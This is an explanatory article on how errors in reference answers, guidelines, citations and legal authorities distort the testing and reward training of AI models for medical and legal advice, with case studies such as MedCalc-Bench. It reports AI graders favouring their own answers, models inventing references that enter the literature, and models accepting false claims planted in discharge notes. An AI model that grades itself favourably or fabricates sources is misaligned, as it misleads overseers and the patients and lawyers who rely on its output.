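# Checking AI advice in medicine and law when the reference answers contain errors

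## What counts as a correct answer in medicine and law?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now answer medical and legal questions for patients, clients and the professionals who advise them. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice. Researchers usually judge the answers by comparing them with examination keys, expert opinions, clinical guidelines, published studies, statutes or court judgments. All of these sources contain mistakes, and developers train models on much of the same material. A model can therefore lose marks for a correct answer or gain them by repeating an error. How much this matters depends on what "correct" means, which differs somewhat between medicine and law.

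### The comparison of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the journal *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group. The study compared three general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general-purpose models did better at every stage. Dennstädt reports the scores in *Medicine*, an article for the news site heise.

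| System | MedQA: match with an answer key (%) | HealthBench: points from AI graders (of 100) | Real clinical queries: physicians' mean rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The MedQA stage used 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the key. Claude answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a gap that a few errors in the key could create or erase. Peer reviewers also warned that the questions and their answers might have been in the general models' training data.

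For the second stage, the researchers took 500 tasks from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection that scores free-text answers against physicians' criteria, and had a panel of three AI models score the answers. In *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth* (2026), the emergency physician John Lee points out that this is awkward because OpenAI made the test, OpenAI's model came first, and the judges included an OpenAI model.

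The last stage used 100 queries that doctors had typed into the hospital's own GPT system. Twelve physicians rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced them. Three physicians rated each answer. Their individual scores agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was reasonably good only after the researchers reduced the four-point scale to "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

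"Accurate" thus meant three things in one paper: agreement with the people who wrote an examination, agreement with written criteria as applied by three AI models, and agreement with physicians who often disagreed among themselves. No stage tracked what happened to patients. Every accuracy figure measures agreement with some reference, so readers need to know what that reference is to interpret the figure.

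The makers of the two losing products objected at once. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging contaminated test data and an undisclosed conflict of interest, and UpToDate complained that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. Oermann stands by the results and the disclosures. Later the same month, physicians graded answers for a rival study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), and OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. For accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points, while the losses of GPT-5.5, a newer model than the one in the first study, exceeded its wins by 21.1 points. But the questions came from OpenEvidence's users, whereas those in the first study came from users of a GPT system. The 149 physicians also compared pairs of answers within their specialty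 instead of rating each answer alone. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. The reference was again a doctor's opinion, so UpToDate's complaint applies to this study as well.

A third test suggests that bias alone does not explain the conflict. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) covers ten systems. OpenEvidence ranks seventh on standardised scenarios and first on real-world ones, so a product's rank depends partly on the test.

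### References, keys and rewards

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) note in *Position* that machine-learning researchers often use "ground truth" to mean a dataset of labels. This usage makes it easy to miss that a label can differ from the fact it is supposed to record. It is clearer to use "ground truth" for what is actually correct and "reference answer" for the answer that graders compare with a model's output. A reference answer estimates the ground truth, sometimes very accurately.

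A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with reference answers or scoring rules. The reference answers make up an answer key. A key is enough to score multiple-choice questions, but free-text advice usually needs a rubric, a list of written criteria that each carry points. Physicians and lawyers are expensive, so researchers often apply the rubric with an AI grader, a model that scores another model's answers. AI graders can be biased. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers when Feng and colleagues had it judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians.

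The same key can also affect what the model learns. In training by reward, a model produces many answers to a question, a program or an AI grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the key to a question about a drug dose contains the wrong option, training rewards answers that match it instead of correct ones, and the model gradually learns the mistake. A later test with the same key then marks that mistake as correct. This is a shared error, meaning that the model and the reference are wrong in the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

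Human ratings can influence training in a similar way. Högberg and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers used the judgments of 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3, and that the researchers themselves warned that the contractors did not represent the people the model would affect.

### What makes a medical or a legal claim true

Whether a medical claim is true usually depends on what happens in the body, not on what doctors believe. A bacterium causes many peptic ulcers, and it did in 1979, when doctors were telling patients to drink milk. Lee recounts that the profession took about twenty years to accept this finding from the Australians who proved it.

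Doctors can't observe such facts directly, however, so they rely on laboratory tests and clinical trials, on guidelines that summarize the trials, and on expert opinion where there are no trials. Lee traces how errors get in. A clinician forms an impression under time pressure and records it as a code. Researchers use those codes to select patients and combine their data, and the resulting findings become guidelines. A reference answer copied from a guideline will contain any errors introduced along the way.

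Some medical facts are also true by convention. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow. The World Health Organization's 2022 criteria require that at least 10% of bone marrow cells be clonal plasma cells. A committee chose that threshold, and nothing else in the patient changes when the count crosses it. Whether a patient meets the criteria therefore depends on a document and its date, much as the answer to a legal question does.

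A legal claim is true because an authority, such as a statute or a judgment, gives it force in a particular place on a particular date. Besides existing, the authority must be current, apply to the case and support the claim. These three conditions together make up the claim's warrant.

One example is whether the US President may dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and consumer protection, without stating a cause. A statute permits removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. The government asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend Slaughter's reinstatement, but the majority refused in *Slaughter v. Trump* (2025),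 stating that a lower court must follow a Supreme Court precedent that directly controls the case, even one in tension with later decisions, until the Supreme Court overrules it. In December 2025 the same court speculated that the 1935 ruling might cover only agencies with purely advisory functions, but accepted that it had to apply the precedent "unless and until the Supreme Court overrules it" (U.S. Court of Appeals, 2025).

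On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, which the official summary calls "a result in search of a rationale".

A medical answer that relies on a mistaken source is therefore wrong, but a legal answer can be correct even if its source was badly reasoned. For example, milk was the wrong prescription for an ulcer in 1979, even though the authorities of the day agreed with it. But a lawyer who told a client in 2025 that *Humphrey's Executor* bound the lower courts was correct, although the Supreme Court now thinks the reasoning in that case was bad.

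The Court, however, says its ruling recognizes what "has been clear for a century", which implies that the judges in 1935 misread the Constitution. If so, "What does the Constitution mean?" and "What must a lower court apply?" had different correct answers in 2025, and anyone who writes a legal test question has to make clear which one they are asking.

### Four defects of a reference

**Plain error.** Some references were wrong when they were written. Lee recounts that the most trusted childcare book told parents for years to lay babies face down, and babies died. The position was dangerous throughout that time. In law, the Supreme Court's June 2008 decision in *Kennedy v. Louisiana* barred the death penalty for the rape of a child, relying partly on a national consensus against it. According to CBS News' *High Court Won't Revisit Child Rape Case*, nobody involved had taken account of a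 2006 federal law that authorised the death penalty for members of the military who commit this crime. The justices voted 7–2 against rehearing the case and added a footnote admitting the omission, which JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to rehear child rape case* (2008) quotes. The holding remained binding even though its account of existing law had been incomplete, whereas the result of a medical trial may not stand if the trial overlooked something.

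Other reference answers were correct when written but are now out of date. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an expert audit of MedGUIDE, a benchmark based on the guidelines of a US network of cancer centres. The audit found that 92.2% of the questions on the most common form of liver cancer still matched the current guideline. For the most common form of lung cancer, whose guideline goes through four to six versions a year, the figure was 43.8%. The researchers had trained several models on newer knowledge, and each scored lower on the outdated lung cancer questions than the model it started from. A developer relying on that answer key alone would have concluded that the update had made the models worse. In law, an answer key can become wrong overnight, as one relying on *Humphrey's Executor* for the FTC did on 29 June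 2026.

Some questions have no single correct answer because they leave out a detail. Whether hormone therapy after menopause does more harm than good depends on when treatment begins. Lee argues that the alarm over a large trial in 2002 arose because reports lumped together women who began treatment near menopause and women who began well after it. Similarly, whether the President can remove the head of an independent agency depends on the agency, since the Court in *Slaughter* left open the position of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. An answer key can allow for such cases. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) uses 512 medical questions on which the verdict of systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a topic, changed over time. One of the three permitted answers is "not enough information". This was the older verdict for 237 of the questions and the latest for 160, so a question with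 no answer may later get one.

**Reasonable disagreement.** Plasma cells range from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists classify borderline ones differently. Gitau argues that when two of them disagree, neither is simply wrong, because their shared standard has never been fully written down. With a 10% threshold, a few such cells can decide a diagnosis. Judges also disagree. In *Slaughter*, Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had given the President "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. The six justices' holding is the law even if the three dissenters had the better argument. But when three haematologists outvote a fourth, their vote doesn't change the cell, and an answer key that records only the winning label leaves out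 their disagreement.

The right repair depends on the defect. An editor can correct a plain error and add a date to an answer that will become outdated, but a question with no answer needs rewriting, and reasonable disagreement calls for an answer key that accepts more than one response. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, similarly separate data labellers' mistakes from unclear instructions, from data with too little information and from questions that depend on personal values. They note that managers who miss these distinctions have treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay the labellers, which leaves a badly designed task unchanged.

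### Is there a ground truth at all?

Högberg and colleagues hold that every ground truth is a human construction because it depends on choices made before anything is labeled. For example, the compiler of a widely used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms put those of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and users can no longer tell which ones they were. Researchers who classified the surface of Mars reached 74% accuracy with 14 types of terrain and 92% with 5, but which set of categories is right depends on what the map is for. Radiologists disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. More data would not remove the need to choose, so Högberg and colleagues want researchers to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results. Gitau concludes that correctness in medicine is coherence with a professional standard, and that 94% accuracy does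 not mean a model matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

The opposing view is that many labels are mistaken about a fact. Harvey and colleagues accept that ground truth may be unknown or contested, but they observe that a label calling a tree a strawberry is wrong even if nobody knows the tree's species. They also argue that labellers can all agree and all be wrong, which is possible only if there is a fact that doesn't depend on their agreement. The history of ulcers is a problem for Gitau's account, because if correctness were coherence with the professional standard, the doctors of 1979 would have been correct and the Australians mistaken. The mushroom example raises the same problem, since a person chose the class but nobody chooses whether the mushroom poisons whoever eats it.

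Högberg and colleagues argue persuasively that datasets do not mirror nature, but it does not follow that a label cannot be false. Separating these two claims resolves much of the disagreement. Their description fits law best, because legislatures and courts construct the law. But what a court held on a given day is a matter of record, so a label that treats *Humphrey's Executor* as good law for the FTC in July 2026 is false, whatever the labeller's perspective.

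The share of disagreement that comes from error depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Those were questions of preference, however, and error would presumably explain a far larger share of disagreements about drug doses or case citations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a set of labels behaves as if there were one shared truth or as if individuals differed in a structured way, and so whether it makes sense to merge the labels into a single answer. The test would help with the plasma cells. It would probably not have helped with the ulcers, because the doctors' answers would have looked like a single shared truth even though they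 were wrong.

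## How often are professional sources wrong?

Researchers have been counting mistakes in professional writing since the 1980s. Their published error rates range from a few thousandths of a percent to more than two thirds. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each group counted as an error and what it divided the errors by.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Medical authors usually back their statements with references, which few readers look up. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers checked these references, covering 32,074 quotations in 22 medical fields. A "quotation" here is any statement attributed to a source, with or without quotation marks. It is an error if it misrepresents the source, but misspelt names and wrong page numbers do not count.

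By this definition, 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). Major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of quotations. In one early study, authors had made claims about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients, made up 7.8%. Many of the studies also counted secondary quotations (5.3%), in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source.

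Baethge and Jergas calculate that another study of this kind could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Deciding what misrepresents a source takes judgement, but reviewers agreed fairly well in the seven studies that reported agreement, with an average kappa of 0.73. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, measures agreement and corrects for chance.

Authors have not become more careful since 1984, the date of the earliest quotations in the pool. An older estimate of the total error rate, 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), seems to show an improvement only because many of the underlying studies divided errors by references, and authors often cite the same reference several times. When Jergas and Baethge divided by an estimated number of quotations instead, the rate for the same 28 studies fell to 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy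 of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5% for original research articles, excluding secondary quotations.

These figures measure how often a reference fails to support the claim it is cited for, not how often medical statements are false. In one of Mogull's examples, a paper cited an article by Lowe for the claim that drinking alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer. Alcohol does raise that risk, but the citation is a major error because Lowe's article is about treatment and contains nothing on causes. A false claim can also have an accurate citation, as happens when an author correctly quotes a mistaken study. A model that copies a published sentence and its reference will also copy any mismatch between them.

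### References to papers that do not exist

Some references in biomedical papers cite work that can't be found. In *Fabricated citations* (*The Lancet*, May 2026), Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to HealthDay (2026), they checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier (a catalogue number) and excluded the other 23%. Their software compared each printed reference with the catalogue record for its number. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they counted a mismatched reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four databases, and as an ordinary reference error if the paper was real but the number was wrong.

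The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 (through mid-February). Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but in a 2025 paper on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were to nonexistent articles credited to real urologists. Review articles, which many doctors read in place of the original studies, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.

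The system's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may be genuine. The fakes that the audit missed are probably a bigger problem. An invented paper has no catalogue number unless a person or a publisher's software attaches the wrong one, so a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that the most blatant fakes are among the excluded 23%.

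A second audit supports that suspicion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some titles had always been unmatchable because software had garbled them or the source was obscure, so the researchers used the share of unmatchable titles from before large language models (LLMs, the technology behind AI chatbots) as a baseline and counted only the excess. Both teams covered PubMed Central, so their results there are comparable.

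| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References examined | 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier | 19.2 million, from a 10% random sample of papers |
| What counts as invented | A title found in none of four databases | The rise in unmatched titles above the level before LLMs |
| Result | 4,046 in almost 38 months | About 8,140 in August 2025 alone |

By the second method, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central pointed to non-existent papers in August 2025, more than sixty times the share that Topaz's team found over the whole period it studied. The rate was highest, at 1.91%, on SSRN, an archive of working papers in law, the social sciences and the humanities. Lawyers have also filed invented citations in court. Topaz's count is best read as a minimum, while the higher estimate would be inflated by anything besides invented references that made titles harder to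 match after 2022.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare the two audits and note that neither proves an AI model wrote any particular fabricated reference. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. But the circumstantial evidence for AI is strong. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested heavy AI use.

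Software that checks citations also makes mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which re-examines survey papers on AI, withdraws the same researchers' earlier finding that 17.0% of citations could not be resolved. The software had read the references from PDF files, and a title it garbles looks exactly like one that a model made up. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 faulty references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. A prevalence figure from such a tool is unreliable until someone has checked a sample of the references it flagged.

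The rate of major errors from ordinary misquotation is about thirty times even the higher estimate for PubMed Central. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, but not wholly invented, are the "bigger and more important problem". They are also much harder to detect, because a database search will confirm that the cited paper exists.

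### Guidelines that rest on weak evidence

Doctors and test designers trust guidelines more than single papers. Guideline committees usually grade the evidence behind each recommendation. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) counted these grades for cardiology in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association and European Society of Cardiology Guidelines, 2008–2018*. Of 2,930 recommendations in the American guidelines, 8.5% had the top grade, which generally requires more than one randomised trial, and 41.5% had the lowest, which mostly means expert opinion. Cardiology has more large trials than most specialties, so the evidence in other fields may well be weaker.

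Advice based on opinion can still be right, but it is less likely to last. In *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*, Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) tracked 619 of the most strongly worded recommendations into the next edition of each guideline. The committees kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and dropped 10.8%. They kept about nine in ten of the recommendations backed by several randomised trials and about three in four of those based on opinion. A dropped recommendation is not necessarily mistaken, since committees also remove advice that has become obvious or irrelevant.

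*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of these, or 40.2%, the practice turned out to be no better than what it had replaced, or worse. That rate can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because the sample over-represents practices that were already under suspicion. Researchers seldom spend money on testing a practice that nobody doubts, and a leading journal has reason to prefer surprising results.

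### Citators that miss or mislabel rulings

Lawyers use a standard tool called a citator to check whether a judgment still holds. It lists the later decisions that cite the judgment and labels those that overrule, criticise or limit it. Since 29 June 2026, for example, a lawyer who looks up *Humphrey's Executor* should see a warning. Lawyers who skip this check risk discipline or a malpractice claim.

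Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared three American citators in *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018). The sample was 357 pairs of cases in which the later case cited the earlier one and at least one citator had labelled the treatment negative. Hellyer read the opinions to see what the later court had done. Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. In a review of the study for the law site Jotwell, Kristina Niedringhaus reports that all three citators recognised a treatment as negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs.

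Hellyer's sampling method probably makes the citators look more accurate than they are, because it excluded any negative treatment that all three services missed. Suppose all 357 treatments in the sample were truly negative and all three services missed another 43. A citator that failed on 119 of the 357 would have an apparent error rate of 33%, but its true rate would be 162 of 400, or about 40%.

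Hellyer's error rates apply only where a later court treated a case negatively. Most citations are neutral or approving, and a citator is correct to show no warning for them. A lawyer who looks up a case at random therefore faces a much smaller risk of error than one in three.

The outright omissions tended to involve unpublished decisions, which matter less as precedents. The mislabelled cases are more worrying. The US Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases in the sample, and each of the three services gave at least one of them a milder label. One service did so for three. Hellyer also found that such a label can cause errors in the entries for other cases.

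The vendors saw these results before publication and disputed some of them. They have since had eight years to improve, so the rates may be out of date. A new comparison should start from a random sample of cases and have lawyers read every later decision that cites them, including those that no citator flagged.

### When errors average out

The number of these mistakes a language model learns depends largely on whether authors make the same ones. The model learns to predict text, so its probabilities roughly follow how often each answer appears in its training text. Suppose 100 authors state the dose of a drug. Forty give the correct dose, and the other sixty are split evenly among six wrong ones. A model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the text will be right 40% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer will always be right, because forty authors give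 the correct dose and only ten give each wrong one. But if all sixty had copied the same wrong dose, the model that gives the most common answer would always be wrong.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the general case. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A perfect imitator of k experts, each of whom supplies an equal share of the answers, learns their average:

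f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

The imitating model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best expert. It can do so if developers lower its "temperature", a setting that concentrates its choice on the most probable answers. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote among the experts, and that vote can score higher than any one of them.

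The researchers tested this with chess. They trained small models on records of games by players below a certain rating, without giving the models the rules. At a temperature close to zero, where a model almost always plays the move it rates most probable, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at a level of about 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a particular blunder was seldom the most probable move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers link this to a lack of diversity in its data.

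In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with facts. They invented people and places that the model could not already know about, and simulated experts who wrote about them. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the texts of 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly.

The false beliefs in that experiment were independent, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share their misconceptions. A model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. For two experts, a and b, the researchers prove that the model can beat both only if

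E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's score on a question, g is the share of the texts on that question which the expert wrote, and E is the average over all questions. In plain terms, whoever knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it.

Medicine does not always meet this condition. Correct accounts of the same study will outnumber one author's mistake about 42 patients. Quoting a study secondhand from a review is more dangerous, because everyone who relies on that review will repeat its mistake. The mistake about ulcers was even worse, because the specialists who wrote the most about them shared it, so giving specialists more weight would have reinforced it.

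In law, a majority vote among sources can give the wrong answer even if every author was right at the time of writing. Judges and textbook writers treated *Humphrey's Executor* as binding for 91 years and have had only a few months to record its overruling. A model that followed the majority would give the old answer.

Both experiments used small models trained only by imitation. Companies also train their products with rewards and connect them to search engines, and either step can correct an error learned by imitation or add a new one. The experiments explain how errors can cancel out, but they do not measure how many remain in a commercial model.

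### False claims in a doctor's style

A model can also pick up an error from a document a user gives it. In February 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a test of this by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims and asked the models to identify incorrect information. Some claims were in real hospital discharge notes, to each of which physicians had added one false recommendation. Others were health myths from social media or came from simulated cases.

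Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the posts from Reddit, an internet forum. One of the notes advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

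The gap between notes and posts is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the two sets contained different claims. The Reddit myths had circulated publicly, so the models' training data probably included rebuttals of them, whereas physicians had made up the false recommendations in the notes for the test. It is better to compare prompts that introduced the same claim in different ways. Models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it, although this made little difference for the social-media posts. When the prompt added that many people believed the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points. The models seem to have learned that doctors are more reliable than crowds, which is a sensible rule in general but fails when the doctor is wrong.

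GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some small models accepted more than 60%. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* notes that models tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. All the models named in these reports are now old. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, so current products probably make fewer such mistakes, but the study cannot show how many fewer.

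### How AI errors return to the literature

Invented references show how a model's mistake can enter the record that later models read. An author asks a chatbot for literature, receives a mixture of real and invented papers, and keeps some of the invented ones without checking. This would explain why invented references are spread thinly across many otherwise ordinary papers instead of filling a few worthless ones. Zhao and colleagues summarise experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models supplied were false.

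Screening stops only a minority of invented references. Moderators at arXiv, an archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, are more likely to reject manuscripts that contain them, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references still get through. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to the versions journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review and editing. Across the four archives, they estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025.

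Corrections are rare after publication. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that Topaz's team identified. Other authors have already cited some of the non-existent studies, and a few of these citations appear in systematic reviews, which guideline committees rely on. The references can then reach the search tools and training data of new models. Models may plausibly repeat them, but neither audit tested this.

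Invented references also become harder to detect as more authors copy them. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as genuine if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even without a record of the work itself. This rule keeps real but obscure sources from being mistaken for inventions, but it also lets an invented reference pass as real once enough authors have copied it.

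## How often are the answer keys wrong?

People who write answer keys can copy mistakes from the sources described in the previous section, and they can also add new ones when they turn a source into a question with a single correct answer. Several teams have checked published keys, and two of them checked the key to MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculation.

### How AI models helped to write a medical key

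Hospital doctors use standard scores to turn facts about a patient into a number that guides treatment. The LACE score, for example, estimates the risk that a patient will die or need to return to hospital soon after going home. A man who arrives as an emergency (3 points), stays four days (4), has other illnesses worth 2 points and visited the emergency department twice in the previous six months (2) scores 11. Calculating the score means finding these facts in the patient's notes and then applying the scoring rule.

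*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can read a patient note and return the right value. It covers 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website many doctors use. For most formulas, an answer within 5% of the answer key counts as correct, but point scores and dates have to match exactly. There are 1,047 test items and about 10,000 more for training.

Paying physicians to work out some 11,000 answers by hand would have been very expensive, so the researchers gave much of the work to AI models. GPT-3.5 searched more than 180,000 public patient notes for ones that suited each calculator. GPT-4 then extracted the values the calculator needs, such as age or blood pressure. According to the paper, medical professionals verified and corrected these values. A script for each calculator then applied the formula to produce the reference answer. The search found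 no usable notes for 21 calculators, so the team generated notes from templates or had clinicians write them.

The human check did not catch everything. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, reproduce a test item about a man with diabetes whose blood had become dangerously acidic. The question is what his anion gap was, a measure of unexplained acid in the blood, after a correction for the protein albumin. The note gives no albumin level. GPT-4 apparently took the man's haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin, which never reaches such a level. With his sodium (136), chloride (101) and bicarbonate (5), the usual formula then gives the answer in the key:

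(136 − 101 − 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = 30 − 32.75 = −2.75

A model that replied that the value cannot be calculated would be right and would lose the mark.

### Three rounds of checking

Ye and colleagues audited the whole test in three rounds, so that they needed physicians only for the worst conflicts. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, check the existing labels for errors. For each item, the model received the note, the question, the label and a record of how the original team had arrived at the label, and it could search the web for the scoring rule. Because a model's answers can vary, they ran the check five times and counted a label as suspect only if at least four runs rejected it. They found 279 suspect labels out of 1,047 (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team picked seven of the suspect labels from his own specialty and agreed with the model's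 criticism of all seven.

Some of the suspect labels relied on misread values, like the haemoglobin. Others came from faulty scripts, including one that counted the same finding twice in the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Still others belonged to questions that did not suit the patient. For example, one required a sodium correction that doctors use when blood sugar is very high, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

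The team hid the old labels in the next round because a reviewer who sees an answer may be inclined to accept it. Gemini received only the note, the question, a search tool and a program for arithmetic, and it could reply that the value could not be calculated. The researchers again ran it five times and accepted a new label if four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. This produced new labels for 887 items and left 160 undecided. In 220 cases the new label differed from the old one by more than 5%, and in another 66 the new label was that the question had no answer. These 286 conflicts make up 27.3% of the test.

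Ye and colleagues treat the closeness of the two results, 26.6% and 27.3%, as a sanity check, but it is a weak one because the same model did both rounds. They acknowledge that a majority vote among five copies of one model removes random slips but not a consistent misreading of a scoring rule.

In the last round, three physicians who co-wrote the paper answered 50 of the items with the greatest conflict. Each item went to one physician, who worked out the answer without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the old one in 10.

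The old label failed on 40 of these 50 items, but the team chose them because their labels conflicted, so the 80% error rate doesn't apply to the whole key. Ye and colleagues present their 27% figure as a minimum because they think the 160 undecided items are probably hard ones on which neither label is reliable. But a conflict doesn't prove that the old label is wrong, and the old label matched the physician on a fifth of the contested items. If the same share held across all 286 conflicts, about 229 old labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test. Errors among the undecided items, or among those where both labels agree, would raise that figure. An earlier clinician review, which Ye and colleagues cite, recommended removing only 10.3% of the items.

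Some of the disputed items have no single answer. Many notes follow a patient for weeks, and the question doesn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. In other cases the rule has changed. For example, doctors compare doses of opioid painkillers by converting them to equivalent doses of morphine. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while its current guideline uses 4.7. A patient on 80 mg a day takes the equivalent of 960 mg of morphine by the older rule and 376 mg by the newer one. Some US states still appear to publish the older rule, so the right answer depends on place and date, as it does in law.

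When Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on MedCalc-Bench in February 2026, the models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower with the old labels than with the corrected ones. Anthropic had published MedCalc-Bench scores a month earlier, at the launch of Claude for Healthcare, and an attempt to reproduce them suggests that the company used the old labels.

### Training a model on the faulty key

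Ye and colleagues also tested how training on such labels affects a model. Different versions of the paper report different results for this experiment. The figures here come from the newest version, which includes the February 2026 tests.

The researchers took two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained them on the same 4,593 questions with the same settings. One copy earned rewards for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. For each question, the model wrote eight answers. Answer i earned the reward

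Rᵢ = 0.1 × Fᵢ + 0.9 × Cᵢ

where F is 1 if a program could read the answer and C is 1 if the answer agreed with the label to within 5%. Otherwise each is 0. The training program then subtracted the average reward of the eight answers:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

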